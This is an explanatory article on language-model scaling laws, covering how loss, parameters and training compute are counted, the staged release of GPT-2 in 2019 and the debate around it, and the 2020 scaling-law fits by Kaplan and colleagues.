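# Scaling laws and the growth of language models from GPT-2 to 2026

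## Parameters, training data, compute and loss

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training runs the network over a large body of text and changes the parameters little by little to improve the predictions. Almost all current language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. The term "large language model" has widened with use, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any large transformer-based model that processes language, computer code, images or tool commands.

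OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model, released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters. By 2026 developers had published models with up to 2.8 trillion, about 1,800 times as many, and the makers of the leading closed models had stopped disclosing their size. Much of this growth was based on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict how well a model performs at its training task from its number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computation used in training.

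### Predicting the next token

Before a network can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Its tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often. Common words end up as single tokens and rare words as several, so English text has more tokens than words. The dataset in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

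The network takes a sequence of tokens, called the context, and assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the network again. Nobody has to label the training data, because the text already contains the correct next token.

The usual score for a prediction is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after processing the first five words, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The unit is the nat, named after the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. A model's loss is the average over many tokens.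 For three predictions with these probabilities, the average would be 1.80 nats, mostly because of the token given a probability of 0.01.

A model that assigned equal probability to every token in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats. No model can reach a loss of zero, because that would require certainty about every next token, and real text often has several reasonable continuations. Nobody knows exactly how low the loss can go.

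A small difference in loss can mean a large difference in the probability a model gives to a passage. If one model's loss is 0.1 nats per token lower than another's, it gives a 100-token passage a probability about 22,000 times higher (e¹⁰), because the advantage multiplies with each token. Losses are comparable only if the models are tested on the same text, which none of them trained on, and use the same tokenizer, since longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions.

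Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is different from how useful the model is. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, notes that loss correlates well with results on many practical tasks. But the correlation is loose enough to be misleading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that results on a test with a pass mark can jump suddenly while loss falls smoothly.

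### Counting parameters

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

Nearly all the parameters sit in the matrices inside the layers. Each layer first performs attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens and needs four matrices of width × width. It then performs a feed-forward step on each token separately, with one matrix that expands the list to four times its length and another that shrinks it back. Those two together hold 8 × width² parameters. Adding the four from attention gives 12 × width² per layer, and so the formula that Kaplan and colleagues use:

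N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

For GPT-2 this is 12 × 48 × 1,600², or about 1.47 billion.

The rest are embeddings, the tables that turn a token into its list of numbers. GPT-2 has one list of 1,600 numbers for each vocabulary entry (50,257 × 1,600, about 80 million) and one for each of the 1,024 positions in its context (1,024 × 1,600, about 1.6 million). These bring the total to roughly 1.557 billion. *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, from OpenAI, gives 1.558 billion, slightly more because the formula omits minor terms.

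OpenAI's early posts and paper gave wrong parameter counts for GPT-2, according to a note in the README of its *gpt-2* code repository. This is why some sources list the smallest GPT-2 at 117 million parameters and others at 124 million.

Whether to count the embeddings matters a great deal for a small model but hardly at all for a large one. The table applies the same arithmetic to the largest GPT-2 and to the smallest and largest models that Brown and colleagues trained, assuming GPT-2's vocabulary for all three.

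| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters in the layers | Embedding parameters | Embeddings as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 12 | 768 | 85 million | 40 million | 32% |
| GPT-2, largest | 48 | 1,600 | 1.47 billion | 82 million | 5% |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 173.9 billion | 0.64 billion | 0.4% |

Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts because the trends were clearer without them. By that measure, their smallest model had only 768 parameters. A model with a single layer of width 8 would have exactly that number, plus about 410,000 embedding parameters, more than 500 times as many. A later, equally influential study, known as Chinchilla after its model, counted all parameters. The two studies gave conflicting advice on how large a model to train with a given amount of compute. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and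 Song (2024) attribute much of the conflict to this difference in counting, combined with the small size of the models in the earlier study.

### Counting training compute

The amount of computation in a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A simple estimate uses only the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D.

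When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 operations per parameter for the forward pass, which produces the prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the loss. The backward pass has to compute two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values passed between layers, and each set costs about as much as the forward pass. That is another 4 operations, hence 6 in all:

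C ≈ 6ND

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues use the more precise count of 174.6 billion parameters and get 3.14 × 10²³. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would take almost ten years to do that many.

The formula omits the computation used to compare tokens during attention. By the operation counts in Kaplan and colleagues, this computation adds a fraction of about context length ÷ (12 × width) to the formula's total, which is 5% for GPT-2 and 1.4% for GPT-3. The omission therefore made little difference for the models of 2020, but it matters more with long contexts. At GPT-3's width, a context of 100,000 tokens would add about two-thirds to the total.

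Compute totals also depend on how operations are counted. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a dataset drawn from the research organisation Epoch AI, counts them as two, as the formula above does. Even entries it rates "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction, so figures given to three digits can look more precise than they are.

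Training compute depends on the product of N and D, so very different models can take about the same compute to train. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion parameters, 325 billion training tokens and 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP, and DeepMind's Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, 1.34 trillion tokens and 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP. The central practical question in research on scaling laws is which split between parameters and tokens gives the lower loss.

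The split between parameters and training data also determines how much compute inference (running the finished model) requires. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. GPT-3 therefore needs about 350 billion operations per token, and Chinchilla needs a quarter as many as Gopher.

Researchers still use this accounting in 2026, and have extended it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), D is the number of tokens processed, so text processed twice counts twice. The paper also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and is then trained to produce more like the better ones. In its simplest form, this takes about 8 operations per parameter for each generated token, 2 to generate it and 6 to train on it.

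### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are dense models, which means they use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its size can be measured by its total parameters, which are all those it stores, or by its active parameters, which are those it uses for one token.

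When calculating the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) gives the example of Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion total parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training compute was 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with 400 billion parameters would have needed about 31 times as much for the same text. Because the total parameter count is a poor guide to a mixture-of-experts model's compute, comparing it directly with the size of a dense model is misleading. The hardware must still hold all 400 billion parameters in memory.

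### Power laws

A power law is a relation of the form y = a·xᵇ. Multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor, whatever the value of x. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b log x, the equation of a straight line with slope b. Scaling plots therefore use logarithmic axes, on which each step is a tenfold increase rather than a fixed amount.

For loss, Zhao gives the basic form as

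L = L∞ + A / C^α

where C can stand for parameters, data or compute, L∞ is the floor, and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. The straight line appears once the floor has been subtracted. Its slope is −α, and α decides how much a given increase in resources is worth.

| Exponent α | Loss above the floor that remains after 10 times the resources | After 1,000 times | Multiple needed to halve it |
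|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 3% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 79% | 50% | about 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 71% | about 1 million |

Language models belong in the lower rows, because the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for parameters, data and compute in 2020 lie between 0.05 and 0.1. In their fit, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. A floor on the loss makes the returns smaller still, because scaling reduces only the part above it. If a model has a loss of 2.2 nats, the floor is 1.7 and α is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in scale halves the 0.5 nats above the floor. The loss falls to 1.95, a reduction of only 11%.

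Researchers have not settled why loss should follow a power law. Zhao describes one candidate explanation: text contains many patterns of steadily decreasing importance, and a model learns the most important ones first. If what remains after the model learns m patterns shrinks as a power of m, and m grows as a power of the resources, then the remaining loss is bounded by a power law in the resources. He presents this as a possible mechanism, and it is not a proof about real language models.

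Scaling "laws" are less general than the name suggests. Each fit describes experiments with a particular network design, data mix, tokenizer and training method, and it can fail when any of these changes or when good text runs out. An error in the estimated loss floor also distorts the exponent, which is hard to notice within the range of the experiments but can cause large prediction errors far outside it. Zhao's test is whether a formula fitted to small runs predicts larger runs left out of the fit.

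### Access to a finished model

After training, the parameters are stored in a file. At two bytes per parameter, this file is about 3 gigabytes for the largest GPT-2 and 350 gigabytes for GPT-3. If a developer publishes the file for anyone to download and run, the model is said to have open weights ("weights" is another word for parameters), and the developer cannot recall the copies. With API access, the file stays on the developer's servers, and users send in text and receive the output. The developer can then monitor use, change the terms or cut someone off.

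## 2019: GPT-2 and its release in four stages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but said in the same post that it would not publish the parameters of the largest version. Over the next nine months it published four versions, from smallest to largest, and a few outside research groups studied the larger ones before their public release. Researchers disagreed from the start about whether releasing the model in stages did any good.

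### Four models trained on links from Reddit

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) described four models that shared a design and a dataset but differed in depth and width. The largest had more than ten times the parameters of OpenAI's previous model, GPT, and was trained on more than ten times as much text.

That text came from a new dataset called WebText. Much of the text in existing large web crawls was unintelligible, so Radford and colleagues relied on people to filter it. They collected pages linked from the forum site Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of other users' approval. After they cleaned the text and removed duplicates, the 45 million links yielded slightly over 8 million documents, or about 40 gigabytes of text. They excluded links made after December 2017. They also excluded Wikipedia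 because many test sets draw on it.

Varied text mattered because it contains examples of many tasks. An article that quotes a French sentence and then translates it, for instance, provides an unlabelled example of translation. Radford and colleagues guessed that a large enough model would learn to perform such tasks because doing so helps it predict the next token. They tested this in the zero-shot setting, where the model gets no task-specific training and sees the task only as text to continue.

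### Results without task-specific training

The first tests measured how well GPT-2 predicted text in datasets built by other researchers. Most used perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 8.63 per word means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 8.63 equally likely words.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | WikiText-103 perplexity | One Billion Word perplexity |
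|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 12 | 768 | 46.0% | 35.1 | 37.5 | 75.2 |
| 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 55.5% | 15.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 |
| 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 60.1% | 10.9 | 22.1 | 44.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,600 | 63.2% | 8.6 | 17.5 | 42.2 |
| Previous record | | | 59.2% | 99.8 | 18.3 | 21.8 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the final word of a passage when a person would need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. People get more than 95% right. The largest GPT-2 model scored 52.7%, or 63.2% when the researchers filtered out very common words, which are rarely the right ending. It set records on seven of eight language modeling datasets. The exception was One Billion Word, whose makers had shuffled its sentences, removing the long-range structure that GPT-2 was good at using.

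Its results on practical tasks were much more uneven. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a document, GPT-2 scored 55, compared with 89 for humans. That matched or beat three of four systems trained on the test's 127,000 examples, although GPT-2 often seemed to rely on shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the document. It could also summarise a news article if the researchers added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") at the end. Those summaries scored barely higher than three random sentences from the article on the standard measure of word overlap. The average score fell from 21.4 to 15.0 without the cue, so the model had learned to treat the abbreviation as a prompt to summarise.

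GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when translating from French. The best system trained without paired texts scored 33.5. Any ability to translate was surprising, because the researchers had tried to remove non-English pages and a later check found only 10 megabytes of French in the dataset. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly without a document to consult. The smallest model did no better than the 1.0% achieved by giving the most common answer to each type of question.

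Radford and colleagues describe the improvement with size as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the parameters improves performance by about the same amount. The table fits this only loosely, and four models are too few to establish the shape of the curve. On LAMBADA, the gain in accuracy per doubling shrinks from about 6 points between the two smallest models to about 3 between the two largest. But on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, the loss falls by about 0.23 nats per word for each doubling at both ends of the range, and by somewhat less in the middle.

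Memorised test answers explain little of this. The team looked for runs of eight words that appeared in both WebText and the test sets, and found an average overlap of 3.2%, less than the overlap between the test sets and their own training data. When it dropped every overlapping LAMBADA passage, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. The models' loss on held-out WebText pages was still falling when training stopped, which gave OpenAI a reason to expect better results from a larger model or a longer run.

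The written samples caused more alarm than any of these scores. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described text that stayed coherent for a page or more. It also reported failures, including repetition, abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water. The model produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, but it could do poorly on technical subjects.

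### A decision to withhold, then a plan in stages

OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. In February it therefore published only the smallest model, the code to generate text from it, and the research paper. It withheld the larger models, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the work, but wanted to limit who could do so at first and give the field time to discuss what such systems might do.

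In its February post, OpenAI promised a further public discussion in six months but set out no sequence of releases. In May, it adopted two mechanisms. Under staged release, it would release the family of models gradually, so that people could study each before the next appeared. Under partnership-based sharing, it would meanwhile give the two largest models to selected researchers in AI and security, because outsiders cannot measure a model's risks without access to it.

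| 2019 | Model published | Share of the largest | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs of all four models, and part of WebText |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

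The outputs OpenAI published in May let people study the withheld models indirectly. They included roughly 250,000 samples for each combination of model and generation setting, enough to train a detector without access to the models' parameters.

By August, four universities and institutes were working with the full model. Cornell University was studying how readers respond to machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism was studying what extremists could do with GPT-2. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was examining whether detectors still recognise the model's text after someone retrains it on a specialised subject. OpenAI also published a non-commercial legal agreement for other organisations to adapt. It planned to release the largest model within a few months, but reserved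 the right to change this plan in response to its partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the technical report that OpenAI published in August and revised in November, describes the gaps between releases as time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. In May, OpenAI had judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest and much less risky than the largest, and had also considered that many groups could already train something similar.

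### Credibility, extremist text and detection

Cornell's Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people whether they found news articles credible. In results that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for articles from the *New York Times*. A person had generated the GPT-2 articles and chosen which ones to show, to imitate a disinformation campaign, so unselected output might do worse. In the post releasing the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI wrote that such findings made it more cautious about releasing models.

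A later Cornell survey asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. According to OpenAI, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the top two scores, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the largest model.

That argument is fair, but only for the last step. The larger jump, 0.65 points, came with the model OpenAI had already published in August. A developer that always compares its next model with the last one released can approve a long series of small increases without ever asking whether the total is acceptable. The survey also measured only part of the danger. OpenAI originally worried about deception at scale, which depends on the cost of producing a thousand articles as well as on how believable each one is, and a reader's rating of a single article does not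 measure that cost.

The Middlebury researchers tested a more specific misuse by fine-tuning GPT-2, or continuing its training on a small, specialised set of texts, for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each. Detectors were not very accurate on this output, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a generator. The work shows that a group with the model's parameters and some skill could produce such propaganda, but not that any extremist group had done so or that it would win more recruits than what such groups already write.

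OpenAI built a detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's text from WebText pages. It identified the output of the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. The requirement is so high because false alarms add up when people write most of the posts. For example, if 1% of a million posts were machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so about five of every six flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten would be correct.

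Even the 95% accuracy held only under favourable conditions, because it depended heavily on how the generator picked its tokens and fell when the generator was fine-tuned. Text from larger models was harder to classify, but detectors trained on it were more accurate and more robust. Detection was therefore an argument for release as well as against it, since people building defences needed output from the strongest model. Publishing the detector also carried a risk, because an adversary could use it to check which texts would escape detection.

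### Replications and larger models

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was apparently the first to reproduce the full-size model. He announced his version in June 2019 in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had never worked with transformers before. The project took him about 200 hours and cost him only €600 to €800, because a Google research programme lent him the expensive hardware for free. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he changed his mind, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* records.

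In late August, after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, and their colleagues published the parameters of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model in *OpenGPT-2*. They estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, again on hardware that Google supplied. For the rest, they relied largely on what was already public. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, used the tokenizer that OpenAI had released with its small models, and rebuilt WebText from the description in the GPT-2 paper.

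Neither copy was exact, and having the same number of parameters does not guarantee the same ability. Leahy had to use a different optimisation method to fit the model into memory, and OpenAI had published too little about its data cleaning for anyone to match it. Still, Gokaslan and colleagues measured perplexities similar to the original's on most datasets. The substitute dataset has stayed in use longer than the model it was made for. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) put its downloads at close to 500,000 a month.

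Other groups also limited what they released. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, decided in May not to release a large GPT-2, and Grover's developers withheld their larger versions. AI21 Labs, a start-up, later released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-size copy. That month researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a GPT-2-type model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the model OpenAI was withholding. OpenAI acknowledged that by November others had released language models larger than its own.

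Withholding the largest model delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months, from the announcement in February to the Brown release in late August. Most groups voluntarily held back, but one team's release meant that anyone could download a 1.5-billion-parameter model of this kind during about the last two months of the staged plan. A threshold set in parameters also loses its meaning as hardware and software improve. Willison (2024) noted that by May 2024 a public program could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

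Two students could match GPT-2 because a donor covered a $50,000 bill. A stronger model could take much longer to match if training it costs far more or depends on methods its developer has not published.

### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers regarded the February decision as a sensible precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The attention suggested by the headline is poor evidence of motive, because a sincere warning would have attracted attention too. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the attempt at a gradual release but doubted that it warranted "all the fanfare".

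The complaint about open research is better supported. Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting the text they produce. OpenAI's own finding about detectors partly supports him. But the outputs OpenAI published in May gave detection researchers a good deal to work with, and its partners had the model itself. Withholding the model made work harder for everyone outside the partnerships. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to reach the GPT-2 team about details of the model and its evaluation but got no answers, so they spent effort reconstructing details that OpenAI could have told them.

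Defenders of the staged release mostly valued it as a precedent or an experiment, without claiming that GPT-2 was very dangerous. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued that a field hoping to build far more capable systems would need past examples of how to handle a high-stakes release, and that someone had to create them. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release a useful experiment because it exposed many details that publication decisions have to get right. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought the staged release did little in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might matter as a precedent.

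Huyen's position fits the evidence best. The plan failed as a barrier before it ended, but as a rehearsal it took little effort and produced a sharing agreement, surveys, a detector and a public record of the reasoning. The rehearsal was limited because nothing went wrong and OpenAI never had to stop. OpenAI had said in August that bad news could change its plans, but nobody learned what finding would have been bad enough. One reason it gave for the final release was that it wanted to provide the community with a full test case. OpenAI withheld the parameters of its next model, GPT-3, and offered API access instead.

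### "No strong evidence of misuse"

In November OpenAI reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for high-volume, low-return work such as spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or actual cases. There are at least three possible explanations: the staged release may have prevented harm, GPT-2 may not have been much use to wrongdoers, or misuse may have happened where OpenAI could not see it. OpenAI would have seen roughly the same thing in each case, so its report does little to show which explanation is right.

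The case for staging is the weakest of these. It depends on showing how the delay prevented harm, and the obvious explanations do not hold up well. The detector was not accurate enough to use alone, and nobody measured whether the public had become more sceptical of online text. If nobody misused a full-size model in September and October, that cannot be because OpenAI withheld its own, since the equivalent Brown model was already free to download. Staging might still have helped between February and August, but there is no comparison case in which OpenAI published everything at once.

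The quiet months are slightly better evidence that the risk was small. A tool that made fraud or propaganda dramatically easier might have left visible traces within nine months, even if the full-size version was public for only the last two or so. The lack of such traces is evidence against large, immediate and obvious harm, but much weaker evidence against a careful operation that mixed generated text with human writing. The Cornell survey imitated that kind of operation, and detectors would handle it worst. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Since the report came out with the largest model, it could not include evidence of what people would do once OpenAI's own version was public.

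Clark later became more cautious about arguments from predicted harm. In a retrospective that Willison (2024) quoted in June 2024, he warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy, because it is so hard to know whether they will occur or how severe they will be. He still stood by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically. In 2019, OpenAI was largely responsible for that monitoring while also deciding whether to publish.

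## 2020: the first scaling laws for language models

The four GPT-2 models were too few to show exactly how loss depends on size. In January 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish published measurements from models spanning six orders of magnitude in size. They fitted formulas to the results and used them to estimate how large a model should be, and how much text it should train on, for a fixed amount of compute.

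### A forerunner at Baidu

The idea that error falls predictably with scale was already a few years old. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu measured how error changes as the training set grows. They cut each dataset into subsets, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the model size that did best on each. They did this for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using roughly 50 years of processor time.

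Error followed a power law in all four fields. The exponents mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas existing theory predicted 0.5 or 1. Language models were among the slowest to improve, and those that predicted whole words had an exponent of about 0.066. At that rate, halving the loss through more data alone would require nearly 40,000 times as much text.

Better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Two quite different designs for predicting words, both older than the transformer, had almost the same exponent. The best model size grew more slowly than the dataset, roughly as the dataset size to the power 0.7. Hestness and colleagues expected every curve to flatten eventually at some minimum error, but none of the real applications they tested had reached it.

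### Size matters and shape hardly does

Kaplan and colleagues worked mainly with transformers. Their dataset, WebText2, extended GPT-2's WebText with Reddit links from January to October 2018, for a total of 20.3 million documents. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and the training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. A standard run updated the parameters 250,000 times, using about 524,000 tokens each time, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the full dataset.

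They first varied the shape of the network while holding the number of parameters roughly constant. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 layers and width of 1,600. Liu and Gore (2026) suggest in *Neural Scaling Universality* that this is because the loss changes very little near the best ratio of width to depth. For the Chinchilla models, they estimate that the best ratio is about 64 and that any ratio from 20 to 180 adds less than 5% to the part of the loss that scaling can reduce. GPT-2's ratio of 33 is within that range.

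Changing the type of network had a larger effect. LSTMs, the older design that Hestness and colleagues had used for much of their language work, matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where more context was available. As transformers grew, they also improved on text unlike their training data. Their loss on books and Wikipedia was somewhat higher than their loss on WebText2 but fell almost in parallel with it.

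### Three power laws and a joint formula

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate law for each resource, under conditions where the other two were not holding the model back.

| Resource | Fitted loss in nats per token | Conditions | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Ample data, training almost to convergence | 16% lower loss |
| Training tokens D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | Large model, stopped when test loss stops falling | 20% lower loss |
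| Compute C | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | Best model size, ample data, small batches | 11% lower loss |

The last row gives compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The large constants depend on the tokenizer, so they have no fundamental meaning. For example, 8.8 × 10¹³ is the number of parameters at which the first formula gives a loss of 1 nat.

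For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first formula gives

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.5 × 10⁹)^0.076 = 58,667^0.076 ≈ 2.30 nats.

For 175 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 503^0.076, or about 1.60 nats per token. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 5, compared with 10 for the smaller model. Both figures assume unlimited data, and the one for 175 billion parameters extrapolates more than a hundredfold beyond the largest model in the experiments.

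To find out what happens when data is limited, the team trained models of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and fitted one formula to all the results:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.738 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

The constants differ a little from those in the table because this is a separate fit. If D is very large, the second term vanishes and the loss depends only on the model's size, while only the data term remains if N is very large. With 22 billion tokens, about the size of WebText2, the formula gives 2.31 nats for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, close to the 2.25 it would reach with unlimited text. A model with 175 billion parameters would reach 2.01 nats on the same data and 1.57 on unlimited text, so the limited data would remove more than half the benefit of the larger model.

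The cause is overfitting, in which the model learns details of its training text that do not help with new text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model with N parameters needs at least about 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to keep this penalty negligible. That is 23 billion tokens for a billion parameters and about a trillion for 175 billion. A model eight times as large needs only about five times as much data. Hestness and colleagues had found the opposite relation, with the dataset growing faster than the best model size.

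In 2019, before Kaplan and colleagues' paper, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published a similar formula combining the two variables. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes how such a formula fits both vision and language models.

### How to spend ten times the compute

The formulas so far apply to models whose training has run its course. A developer with a fixed budget can also train a larger model and stop sooner. To compare the options, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after S updates:

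L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The first term is the loss the model would reach with unlimited training, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. Here S is the number of updates needed with very large batches, where a batch is the set of tokens processed before each update. Larger batches reduce the number of updates, but above a critical size they waste compute. The team found that this critical size roughly doubles each time the loss falls by 13% and does not depend directly on the number of parameters.

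The allocation rule follows from these relations:

1. Training compute is 6 × N × B × S, where B is the batch size in tokens. With compute fixed, a larger model leaves room for fewer updates.
2. A larger model lowers the first term of the loss and raises the second. The total is lowest when the second term is about 10% of the first (0.077 ÷ 0.76), so training should stop while the loss is still about 10% above its eventual level.
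3. Since that percentage is the same for every budget, both terms shrink in proportion to the total loss L. N must therefore grow as L^−13.2, B as L^−4.8 and S as L^−1.3. These powers are the reciprocals of the fitted exponents 0.076, 0.21 and 0.76.
4. Multiplying N, B and S shows that compute grows as L^−19.2. Model size therefore grows as compute to the power 13.2 ÷ 19.2, or about 0.69.

The paper gives 0.71 for this prediction. The team also measured the exponent directly, by finding which model size had the lowest loss at each level of compute, and got 0.73. The matching exponents were 0.24 for batch size and 0.03 for the number of updates. The number of training tokens is batch size times updates, so its exponent is 0.27:

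N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about 5.4 times larger (10^0.73) on about 1.9 times as many tokens (10^0.27). Nearly all the extra tokens go into larger batches, which many processors can work on at once. The number of updates, which must happen one after another, rises by only 7%.

Applied over several orders of magnitude, the rule changes the balance between parameters and text drastically. These are the values from the paper's fitted constants:

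| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 15 |
| 10 | 7.0 billion | 37 billion | 5.3 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 201 billion | 129 billion | 0.6 |

The compute figures are theoretical minimums for very small batches, and training at the critical batch size takes about twice as much compute. The last row is far outside the range of the experiments. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected the rule, finding that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

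At the time, researchers usually trained a model until its loss had almost stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 2.7 times larger, stopped early, would reach the same loss with 65% less compute. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". They also calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size would need at most 20% more training compute, and noted that the smaller end of that range is useful when the cost of running the model matters.

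### Limits the team identified

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theory for any of their laws, which made it hard to know when the laws could be trusted. They were not especially confident in their critical batch size formula outside the range they had measured. The joint formula fitted poorly for the smallest dataset, where one pass through the text took only 40 updates. They also had not tuned their methods for preventing overfitting.

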